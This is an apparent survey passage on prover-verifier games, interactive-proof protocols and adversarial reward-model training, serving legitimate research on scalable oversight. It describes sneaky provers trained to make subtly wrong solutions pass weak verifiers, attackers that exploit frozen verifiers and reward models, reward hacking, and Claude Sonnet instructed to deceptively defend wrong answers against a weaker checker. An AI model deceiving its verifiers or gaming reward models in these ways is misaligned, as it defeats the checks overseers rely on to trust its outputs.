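In the other direction, a verifier that moves first can always bring its loss to zero by grading every solution perfectly, so its loss at equilibrium must be zero. It must therefore give a score of 1 to every correct solution from the helpful prover and a score of 0 to every wrong solution, since the sneaky prover would otherwise submit a wrong solution that scored above 0. The new step is to show that the helpful prover solves every problem. If it got one wrong, it could get a higher reward by switching to a correct solution, whatever the verifier's scores, so this would not be an equilibrium.

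Real language models cannot implement every deterministic rule, so in practice Kirchner and colleagues look for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions. The verifier should also rarely accept wrong solutions produced with a limited amount of optimisation.

Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the definition's version of completeness mixes checkability with correctness. Suppose a prover solves 60 percent of problems, and its verifier accepts all of its right solutions and rejects all of its wrong ones. A user could rely on that verifier completely, yet the pair fails the 2024 definition because the prover fails on the other 40 percent.

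### Three ways to reward the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards, and the signed relative convincingness reward worked best. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and training subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether right or wrong. A solution above the average gets the difference as a reward if it fits the role, or as a penalty if it doesn't.

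The correctness-gated convincingness reward gives a solution the verifier's raw score if it fits the role and −2 otherwise. The third reward is the raw score, with no roles. Kirchner and colleagues call training with it "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Suppose the verifier scores four solutions to the same problem at 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the first and third are correct. The average score is 0.5.

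| Solution | Score | Score minus average | Signed relative, helpful role | Signed relative, sneaky role | Correctness-gated, helpful role | Correctness-gated, sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −2 |
| B, wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| C, correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| D, wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the signed relative reward gives the correct solution C −1 and the wrong solution B −0.5. This breaks the theorem's first condition, which requires that the helpful prover always earn more for a right answer than for a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues did this deliberately, so that the prover would prioritize being convincing over being right (or wrong). The correctness-gated reward meets the condition, apart from the different range of the scores, but training with it worked less well.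 The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5. If the verifier had been improving steadily, it would have become harder to fool each round.

### When style gives the answer away

The difference is probably due to a version of the "tells" that Anil and colleagues warned about. After round 0, much of the verifier's training data comes from the two roles, and most of the helpful solutions are right while most of the sneaky ones are wrong. If the roles also write in different styles, the style becomes a tell. For example, if 95 percent of helpful solutions are right and 95 percent of sneaky ones are wrong, a verifier can label 95 percent of the solutions correctly from style alone.

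Balancing the training data does not prevent this. Each earlier prover contributes as many correct solutions as incorrect ones, but that balance evidently applies to its two roles combined, because Kirchner and colleagues report that correctness and role are still strongly correlated.

The OpenAI researchers measured the problem by training a very small model, the discriminator, to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They trained a new discriminator for every 400 steps of the prover's training and reported its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen helpful solution as more likely to be helpful than a randomly chosen sneaky one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

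With the signed relative reward, the AUC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 for all of the last round. With the correctness-gated reward, the two roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

The rewards in the table may explain why. Under the correctness-gated reward, a sneaky prover that writes a correct solution gets −2. It can raise this to −1 by being wrong, as in solution D, even though the verifier finds D the least convincing of the four. The quickest way to increase its reward is therefore to give wrong answers, whether or not they are convincing. Under the signed relative reward, C and D both get −1, so an unconvincing wrong answer gets no more than an unconvincing right one. The sneaky prover benefits from being wrong only if the verifier finds its solution convincing.

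Two things weaken this account. First, the low AUC in the last round may have a more mundane cause. In later rounds the sneaky prover takes longer to begin giving mostly wrong answers, and until it does, both roles probably write much the same correct solutions. Second, Kirchner and colleagues tuned the data mixture for the signed relative reward and reused it for the correctness-gated reward, which could have put the correctness-gated reward at a disadvantage. They present the link between separation and poor robustness as a hypothesis.

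### How hard the verifiers were to fool

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. This doesn't by itself show that the verifier improved, because the helpful and sneaky roles share one set of weights, and training the helpful role may have interfered with training the sneaky one.

Kirchner and colleagues therefore froze the verifier from each of five rounds and trained three kinds of new attacker against it, one for each reward. These attackers played only the sneaky role. For the first two rewards, the researchers counted an attack as successful once 95 percent of the attacker's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's right ones. For the third, the raw score, an attack succeeded when reward hacking drove the attacker's accuracy below 20 percent.

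All three kinds of attacker generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. The larger verifiers were also harder to exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier from after round 0. When it had a thousandth, the signed relative and raw-score attackers kept finding exploits until round 4.

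These attackers were held out, because none of their solutions went into the verifier's training data. Two of the three also pursued a different reward from the one used in training. But they were the same kind of model as the prover and also searched by reinforcement learning. Kirchner and colleagues describe the tests as "far from complete" and mention attacks they did not try, such as using the verifier's weights to search for inputs that fool it. Counting steps measures how hard an exploit is to find for one kind of attacker, and as in the 2021 tests, an exploit may exist even if no attacker finds it.

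A second test, best-of-$n$ selection, needs no attacker. The prover writes $n$ solutions and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. A larger $n$ makes it more likely that at least one wrong solution gets an unusually high score. Suppose every correct solution scores 1, and each wrong solution has a 1 percent chance of scoring 2 and otherwise scores 0. Given one correct and one wrong solution, this verifier picks the correct one 99 percent of the time, but given 100 of each, it picks a correct one only about 37 percent of the time.

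Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem from each round's helpful prover and made every set half right and half wrong, so that a verifier would not score well just because its prover was usually right. The verifier's choices were correct more often in later rounds. Each verifier judged solutions from its own round's helpful prover, so some of the improvement may have come from solutions that were easier to judge.

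The experiment with the raw-score reward is a useful comparison because it has no sneaky role. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20 percent, then added right and wrong solutions from throughout its training to the verifier's data. The resulting verifiers also tended to become harder to exploit, so part of the benefit seems to come just from retraining on what the prover has found. But when they tested these verifiers against attackers using the other two rewards, robustness rose in only some rounds.

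### How large the verifier should be

Training went much the same way when the verifier's pretraining compute was between about 1/1000 and 1/60 of the prover's. It went wrong when the verifier used less or more than that.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. One sample solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens with several sentences about introducing "useful concepts" and "useful notations", and ends with the answer that he paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the provers were strong, but their solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

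Kirchner and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each failure. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, however clearly the prover writes them. A verifier that closely resembles the prover may make mistakes that the sneaky prover can easily simulate and exploit. They also acknowledge that both failures might come from poor settings, since they tuned the data mixture only for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

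The raw-score experiments partly support this. Mid-sized verifiers also gained the most robustness from repeated rounds in these experiments. Verifiers gained less if they were the same size as the prover or had at most a thousandth of its compute.

If the second explanation is right, a copy of the prover is a poor choice of verifier even though it is the most capable one available. A developer would also have to keep the gap between the two models within limits as the prover improves. The experiment varied the verifier's size for only one prover, so it cannot show whether the same limits would work for a stronger prover.

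### Whether people could check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues then recruited 75 people to do the verifier's job. Participants saw one problem and one solution at a time and had 45 seconds to decide whether the solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions in random order and never learned whether their judgements were correct. Nobody worked for more than four hours, to limit the effects of practice and tiredness. The researchers removed four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements in all.

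The solutions people checked came from the starting model, the prover trained only for correctness, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. People checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster as the rounds went on. By the end, they could check them as well as the starting model's, though the helpful prover solved many more problems. The gain is relative to the first rounds of the game, so checkability training preserved the starting model's legibility but did not improve on it.

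The experiment's most important result is that training the prover to write solutions a small model could check more easily also seems to have made them easier for people to check. The prover's training used no human judgements, and the verifier that shaped its solutions had about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

The comparison provides little evidence about very easy or very hard problems, because the study left out the roughly one third of problems in each round for which all 128 attempted solutions were right or all were wrong. The study also asked people to judge whether the whole solution was valid, while the experiment's own test of correctness checks only the final answer. If the study scored people by that test, it counted them as wrong when they rejected a muddled derivation that ended in the right number. This would exaggerate people's errors on the correctness-only prover,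 whose solutions were often muddled but reached the right answer.

Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found it harder to spot the flaws in sneaky solutions from later rounds, but the evidence for this second human result is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" because practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice would have improved people's performance on the later rounds and hidden a real increase in deceptiveness, while fatigue or boredom would have worsened it even if the solutions were no harder. The finding that raw-score training did not make solutions easier for people to judge comes from the same pilot.

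The solutions themselves are better evidence that the sneaky prover became subtler. One from round 0 contains three false calculations: 45 + 90 = 110, 3 × 60 = 150 and 150 − 110 = 33. In OpenAI's examples about Shawna's father, the round 1 sneaky prover multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. The round 3 prover takes Shawna to be five times as old as Aliya, when the problem says three times. Its arithmetic from there to the father's age, 75, is correct, so checking only the calculations would not reveal the error.

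Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of many such solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating within each solution stayed very low. The flaws were becoming confined to one part of each solution, but GPT-4 could still find them.

### What legibility cost in accuracy

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They adapted the idea from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), in which Leike defined a performance tax as the ability a model loses when developers align it.

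Kim and Lee give accuracies of about 60 percent for the model trained to be checkable and 80 percent for the one trained only for correctness. OpenAI says the checkable model achieved half the improvement of the correctness-only model, which would put the starting model at roughly 40 percent.

The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round. This may be partly because later rounds were longer, since each round in the main run ended only when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. Kirchner and colleagues also ran rounds of fixed length and saw no qualitative difference. Accuracy tended to drop towards the end of a round, which they suspect is because the helpful and sneaky roles share weights.

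Kim and Lee repeated the experiment with small open models, using Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They made several changes to speed it up, including giving the sneaky prover the correct answer so that it knew what to avoid. The outcome was similar, with a larger tax:

| Accuracy on school mathematics problems | Percent |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Trained for correctness only | 57.0 |
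| Helpful prover from the game | 22.3 |

The game produced about a quarter of the improvement that correctness-only training did. Here too, the helpful prover's accuracy eventually began to fall. In round 4, the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores in the time allowed, and Kim and Lee stopped there. They did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

The size of the legibility tax probably depends on the experiment's setup. The prover had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text, so pressure to write clearly may have restricted its reasoning. For this reason, Kirchner and colleagues said their measurement might be "overly pessimistic" and suggested giving the two jobs to separate models, which Kim and Lee later did. Kirchner and colleagues could also have stopped training the correctness-only prover earlier, when its solutions were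 less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

### Dependence on answer keys

Every step of the method depends on an answer key. The key provides the labels for the verifier's training data and determines whether each prover's solution fits its role.

Even school mathematics has imperfect answer keys. *KisMATH* (2025) checked 1,000 GSM8K test problems by reviewing those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the key, and found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions. This method would miss any error that o3 shared with the key. In a prover-verifier game, a wrong key reverses the provers' roles for that problem, so the sneaky prover earns a reward for the right answer and the next verifier learns to reject it.

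Kirchner and colleagues also enlarged their training set with problems written by ChatGPT, some of which may have had wrong answers. In a preliminary check, verifiers trained on real and synthetic problems were about equally accurate. Having a couple of percent of labels wrong is probably tolerable while the verifier's own error rate is much higher. Wrong labels matter more as the verifier improves, because soundness depends on avoiding even rare errors.

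School mathematics also suited the experiment because its solutions are short and follow a standard pattern, and each step can be put into words. Kirchner and colleagues contrast this with face recognition, which people do easily, though they can hardly explain in writing why a face belongs to a particular person. A prover could write little that would help a verifier with that task, with or without an answer key.

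For subjects with few answer keys, the researchers suggest training on many kinds of problems that do have known answers, in the hope that the model will also write checkable solutions in those subjects. They trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

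## Later prover-verifier games: a separate translator and several rounds of questions

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the prover's work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, however messy its working. A translator then reads the problem and the solver's working, and writes a solution that a weak verifier can check. They named this the decoupled prover-verifier game.

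### A translator that repeats the solver's mistakes

The translator plays a faithful role and a sneaky role. In the faithful role it must end with the same final answer as the solver, and this match is the definition of faithfulness. In the sneaky role it must end with a wrong answer. The translator's reward is

$$R_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\, r\big(v(x,\tau),\,f\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\, r\big(v(x,\tau'),\,1-c\big).$$

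Here $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are the faithful and sneaky translations of the solver's working on problem $x$, and $v$ is the verifier's score. The number $f$ is 1 if $\tau$ keeps the solver's answer, and $c$ is 1 if $\tau'$ is correct. The reward $r$ meets the same two conditions as in the 2024 game. The only substantial change is that the first term uses agreement with the solver instead of correctness.

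The translator must be faithful to the solver's solution even when it is wrong. If the translator had to fix mistakes, it would have to solve the problem itself, and the conflict between being right and being clear would return. Instead, it passes the mistake on and leaves it for the verifier to catch.

Kim and Lee proved that the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound exactly when they belong to a verifier-leading equilibrium. Completeness now means only that the verifier accepts the faithful translation whenever the solver is right. The proof largely follows the 2024 one but adds the case where the solver is wrong and both roles try to get a wrong answer accepted. A sound verifier scores every such attempt at zero, so neither role gains by rewording it.

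The theorem requires that a more convincing solution always earn more, but the reward used in training breaks this condition when the solver is wrong. A faithful translation that scores far above average then earns less than one that scores just above average. This presumably discourages the translator from practising deception in its faithful role.

Faithfulness also covers only the final answer. The translator is told to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward does not depend on whether it does. A good translation may therefore give a user grounds for trusting the answer without showing how the solver found it.

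### What the translator preserved

On 1,024 test problems, the translated solutions were right 56.9 percent of the time and the solver's own solutions 57.0 percent, a difference of one problem. In the ordinary game, accuracy had risen from 9.6 to 22.3 percent. The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8 percent of problems.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Copying an answer is easy, so the translator was very likely to preserve the solver's accuracy. There is little evidence that the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. But Kim and Lee trained for eight rounds and report this number of steps for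 only two. They also did not ask people to check any of the translations.

One of their samples raises a doubt about whether training makes faithful translations easier to check. The problem asks for the total number of books a library lends over two days, with 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. Before training, the faithful translation was wordy but showed every step, including the final sum of 42 and 126. After eight rounds, it works out the 126 and then gives the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The two solutions now differ in little except the final number, and the faithful one no longer shows the addition that would help a reader see why 126 is wrong.

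The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the translator starts from the solver's working, whereas the ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of prior reasoning could have been another main cause of the ordinary prover's low accuracy. A fairer test would let that prover reason in private first, as many current models do. The experiment makes it plausible that splitting the work removes the legibility tax, but it does not separate the effect of the split from that of thinking before writing. The models were also small and are now old (Llama-2-7b-chat dates from 2023 and Qwen2-1.5B from 2024).

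### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games so far, the prover decides what to show and the verifier can only judge it. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions. This helps because the prover cannot know the questions in advance, as a textbook example from the theory of interactive proofs shows. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and two graphs are the same if relabelling the points of one can produce the other. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs are different. The verifier secretly picks one of them, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it picked. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover has to guess, and repeating the test soon exposes the false claim.

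Hammond and Adam-Day's framework covers several such protocols. The last column below gives the class of problems each protocol can solve when the prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier has limited time.

| Protocol | What happens | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Single message (the 2021 game) | One prover sends one message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur | A helpful or misleading prover sends one message, and the verifier does not know which | MA |
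| Debate | Two provers argue for opposite answers over several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | The verifier questions one prover over several rounds | PSPACE |
| Two-prover interactive proof | The verifier questions two provers that cannot confer | NEXP |

NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check quickly, such as the factors of a number. MA also lets the checker toss coins and make occasional errors. PSPACE contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP allows proofs too long for the verifier to read in full, but the verifier can still test them by questioning the two provers and looking for contradictions. These classes describe what a protocol could achieve with ideal players, and a neural network may learn much less.

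### Training for the worst case

The average loss in the 2021 game can favour a useless verifier, as the earlier example with two imperfect checks showed. Hammond and Adam-Day replace it with

$$\mathcal{L}_v = W_1 + W_0, \qquad \mathcal{L}_p = W_1 - W_0,$$

where $W_1$ is the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and $W_0$ its highest error rate on any false claim. The verifier tries to lower both. The prover tries to lower $W_1$ and raise $W_0$.

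In the earlier example, a verifier that tosses a coin to choose between the two checks has a worst-case loss of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The useless verifier has a worst-case loss of 1, half from the true claim and half from the rare false one, so this loss correctly ranks the coin-tossing verifier as better. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that, with this loss and several rounds of messages, the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate verifier-leading equilibria, as long as at least one valid system exists.

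Nobody can measure an error rate over every possible claim. Ordinary training on average error is enough for problems regular enough that a large sample includes cases nearly as bad as the worst. For other problems, a third model can act as an adversary and search for the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. The experiments used simpler training, so they are better evidence about the effect of asking questions than about the worst-case objective.

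### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns that the claim is true and nothing more. In the graph example, the verifier already knows which graph it picked, so an honest prover's reply tells it nothing new. The formal test uses a simulator, a model no more powerful than the verifier. If the simulator, without access to the prover, can produce conversations that look like the real ones, the verifier learned only what it could have produced alone.

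Hammond and Adam-Day turn this test into a game by adding the simulator and a second verifier, which tries to elicit replies that the simulator cannot imitate. The prover receives a penalty when the imitation fails. In a small experiment on graphs, the gap between real and simulated conversations tended to shrink as the penalty grew.

The aim is to keep users from copying a model by querying it, or from gaining private information or dangerous capabilities through the conversation. This conflicts with legibility, because a solution that people can follow usually teaches them something about how to reach the answer, which a zero-knowledge proof must not do.

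### Questions about graphs and programs

In the main graph experiment, the prover had to show that two graphs were the same, the reverse of the textbook example. The experiment used 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each, and the verifier's network was too shallow to solve every pair alone. The verifier learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly when it could question a single prover, but it did not improve under the other protocols. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has an easy strategy of naming a random point in one graph and asking for its counterpart in the other. A verifier that only receives a message cannot do this, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. The result shows that questions help when a good one is easy to find, but it is a poor basis for ranking the protocols.

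A second experiment used 4,877 programming problems. Each came with a correct solution written by a person and a copy into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. The median bug changed seven characters. In the single-prover protocol, GPT-4o argued that the program was correct whether or not it was, and GPT-4o-mini asked questions and gave a verdict. Both models went through eight rounds of expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on the conversations in which it earned a reward.

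Every protocol did better on new problems than a verifier trained alone. Questioning one or two provers gave the largest improvement in accuracy, around 11 percent. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time, as a rough measure of worst-case error. Questioning two provers did best on that measure.

Part of the 11 percent may come from a weak baseline. Expert iteration keeps only the conversations in which the verifier was right, so a verifier that starts out rejecting most programs trains mainly on its correct rejections and then rejects even more. This happened both to the verifier trained alone and in debate. To counter it, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the true answer in some of its training conversations, starting at 80 percent of them and falling to zero. The verifier trained alone became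 much more accurate, while the accuracy of the interactive protocols changed only a little, so the advantage of asking questions probably shrank. Replacing the verdicts also improved every protocol's worst-case performance.

Prover-verifier games differ from debate mainly in when the opponent takes part. A prover-verifier game uses a deceptive opponent in training, and afterwards the verifier faces a single prover. In debate, the judge hears an opponent on every answer it judges. This can tilt the judge towards rejection, as in the programming experiment, where one debater needs to find only one bad line while the other has to defend them all. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave judges a stronger model's answer and its defence, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree. The critic improved the verdicts for three of five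 pairs of models, reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic to read.

### Verifiers with a known error rate

None of these experiments can show how often a trained verifier would accept a wrong answer from an unfamiliar prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training only the prover. A person writes the verifier as a program and proves mathematically that it is sound.

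Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. Such a proof can be short. For example, a prover can show that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53 by pointing out that 53 divides both numbers and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both numbers also divides their difference, so no common divisor is larger than 53.

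The prover can learn by imitating conversations that ended in acceptance, or by reinforcement learning with a reward each time the verifier accepts. It may still fail on some questions, but the verifier remains sound on all of them. If the verifier accepts the prover's answers 90 percent of the time and would accept a wrong answer at most 1 percent of the time, then at least 89 percent of the answers are right. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require an answer key, but someone has to write the verifier, and no one knows how to write a sound one for, say, the quality of an essay. Hammond and Adam-Day chose learned verifiers because they expect them to scale better to real systems.

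Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask what a person can guarantee by questioning a language model. In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap, then picks one at random and checks it against the records. If the list has $J$ requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correct check exposes the problem with probability at least $1/J$, whatever the model says. Each passed check therefore adds a known amount of evidence, and the organiser accepts the claim once the total passes a threshold fixed in advance.

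This is practical only if each check provides enough evidence. With 100 requirements and an organiser who makes a mistake in one check out of ten, it takes more than 300 passed checks to guarantee that the chance of accepting a bad schedule is at most 5 percent. Going through the list once would take 100. Random checks work better when each is likely to expose a false claim. A standard randomised test of a matrix multiplication exposes a wrong result at least half the time, so five correctly performed checks reduce the chance of accepting one to about 3 percent. Adding checks also makes it more likely that someone's mistake will cause a true claim to fail.

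### A deceptive prover against a weaker verifier

Zhang and colleagues also ran a stress test between two language models, without people. It used a protocol from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), developed for existing models with no further training. The prover gives an answer supported by three to five short claims. The verifier then accepts, rejects, or challenges the claim that looks weakest, for up to 12 rounds.

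The prover was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the verifier was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. They discussed 198 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. The prover received the correct answer and was told to defend a wrong one. A naive version of the prover argued for a plausible wrong answer and fooled the verifier on 12 questions (6.1 percent). A strategic version was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. It succeeded on 18 questions (9.1 percent). The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.307).

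Zhang and colleagues do not treat either rate as a bound on soundness. Soundness covers every possible prover, but they tried only two sets of instructions, so the test does not limit how often a cleverer argument would succeed. Their theorem also requires checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, but Haiku chose its own questions and accepted arguments it judged good enough.

The rate varied in their other results. When Sonnet tried to answer the same 198 questions correctly, its first answer was wrong on 47, and Haiku accepted 7 of those wrong answers unchanged, or 14.9 percent. Haiku thus accepted honest mistakes more often than deliberate deception, perhaps because the mistakes fell on harder questions, although 47 cases are too few for a precise comparison. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge, Haiku accepted 32.1 percent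 of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25.0 percent of the right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer to those questions was correct.

The deceptive prover also could not learn from its failures, unlike the attackers that OpenAI trained against frozen verifiers, so this was a much easier test for the verifier.

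## Adversarial training of reward models when no answer key exists

The games described so far relied on known right answers, which short stories and career advice do not have. If an attacker finds a response that a reward model scores unusually highly, the response may exploit a flaw in the reward model, or it may be good. Labelling it as bad without checking could teach the reward model to penalise good writing. Researchers have tried replacing the missing label with a stronger model's answers or a second reward model's score.

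### A stronger model's answers as the standard

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) sets up a game between a reward model $r$ and a policy $\pi$:

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{gold}}\,[r(x,y)]$$

The policy tries to raise the average score of its own responses. The reward model tries to score them below a set of "golden" responses to the same prompts. Ideally people would write the golden responses, but in the experiments GPT-4 did, for about 20,000 queries. A KL limit keeps the policy near its starting point, and the reward model must also keep predicting the choices people made in an ordinary preference dataset. Its training loss therefore has two parts,

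$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(\text{golden over policy}) + \beta_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(\text{human choices}),$$

where both terms are the Bradley-Terry loss and $\beta_2$ sets the weight of the human data.

Before the game, the reward model matched 63.0 percent of human choices on test pairs. Over three rounds this rose to 66.7, 67.1 and 67.6 percent. Further training on the human data alone raised it to only 63.5 percent, so most of the gain came from the new pairs. A policy trained with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from ranked pairs of responses, beat its starting model on 74.2 percent of prompts when the game's reward model ranked the responses, and on 68.9 percent when the original reward model did.

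The weak point is the assumption that a golden response is always better than the policy's, which becomes less true as the policy improves. The reward model can also learn to rank golden responses higher by recognising GPT-4's style. Without the human-choice term, its accuracy fell to 56.6 percent, lower than before the game, as one would expect if it had learned to spot GPT-4's writing. The experiments measured accuracy and the quality of the policy, so they leave open how hard the new reward models were to exploit.

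### A second reward model as the standard

Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech developed Adv-RM, which trains a separate attacker and uses a second reward model to check whether an attack has worked. If the model under attack gives a response a high score and the second model gives it a very low one, the response is probably bad and unlike anything in the training data.

Call the target's score $R_1$ and the second model's score $R_2$, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simplest attacker would maximise the gap between them. But a gap can also open up on a good response, if both models like it and one likes it much more. Bukharin and colleagues therefore give the second score a weight $\lambda$ greater than 1:

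$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's responses to prompt $x$. In training, the attacker's actual reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T(x) \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the constant $C$ is meant to make any response below the threshold worse than any response above it. The paper's appendix sets $C$ to −25, which in this formula would add 25 points. That must be a slip, because it would reward failed attacks.

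The table shows three invented responses with $T = 0$, $\lambda = 10$ and $C = 25$.

| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_1 - R_2$ | $R_1 - 10R_2$ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good, but overrated by the target | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| B: bad, and only the target likes it | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| C: gibberish that both models dislike | −0.5 | −4 | 3.5 | 39.5 | −25.5 |

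Only B is a useful attack, yet it has the smallest plain gap. The weight eliminates A and the threshold eliminates C. By a strict measure of success, the full method worked on 92.9 percent of prompts, compared with 16.4 percent with equal weights and none without the threshold. Bukharin and colleagues tried weights of 8, 10 and 12, which in effect make the attacker search for responses that the second model scores very low and the target scores above average.

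### From attacks to training data

A filter then removes the weaker attacks. It keeps a response only if the target still scores it above $T(x)$ and the weighted difference $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ has a z-score above 1.96. The z-score is the number of standard deviations the difference lies above the average for the starting model's responses. If those responses average 0 with a standard deviation of 9, response B has a z-score of 2.3 and passes. In a normal distribution, about one value in 40 has a z-score above 1.96.

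Each surviving attack becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The preferred response comes from the starting model, and the target reward model must score it above the starting model's average for the prompt. No one has to read either response. The target scores the rejected response higher in every pair, and training the next reward model on these pairs is meant to correct that error.

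Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. Using more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another and the model overfits to them. Training from scratch probably also reduces overfitting, since the model learns the attacks alongside the ordinary comparisons rather than after them. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* compared retraining from scratch with updating the previous round's reward model. After three rounds, the updated model was 64.2 percent accurate, against 67.6 percent for the retrained one. The updated model's predicted probabilities were also about three times as far from the real frequencies of human choices, and it failed to improve the policy in the third round.

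### How well disagreement tracks quality

To check whether disagreement indicates a bad response, Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They relabelled a preference dataset with it, then trained two smaller reward models on that dataset, varying only the random order of the training data. Disagreement between the two was almost unrelated to quality on the starting model's ordinary responses (a correlation of −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's responses.

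This explains why Adv-RM uses disagreement to find attacks, whereas some earlier methods subtracted it from the policy's reward. For ordinary responses, that penalty would be mostly noise. The contrast between ordinary responses and attacks is partly statistical, because the attacks span a much wider range of disagreement, which makes any real relationship easier to see. But the attacker produces the extreme cases in which disagreement is a useful signal.

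In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) later tested whether disagreement between preference models predicts ranking errors, which are closer to what a reward model needs to fix. They trained five models on separate sets of prompts and compared their average verdict with that of a language model treated as the source of truth. The average verdict was wrong on 24.3 percent of new comparisons overall, and on 40.6 percent of the tenth with the most disagreement. Disagreement therefore helps locate errors, but the verdict was still right more often than not in that tenth, so automatically reversing it there would do more harm than good. They propose sending such cases to people for labelling. Adv-RM can do without human labels only because its attacker and filter select cases where the correct ranking is much less in doubt.

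### How often the attacks succeeded

With the 70-billion-parameter stand-in, an attack succeeded by the standard measure if the target preferred it to another response and the stand-in disagreed. It succeeded by the strict measure if the target scored it above average and the stand-in scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The table gives results on test prompts.

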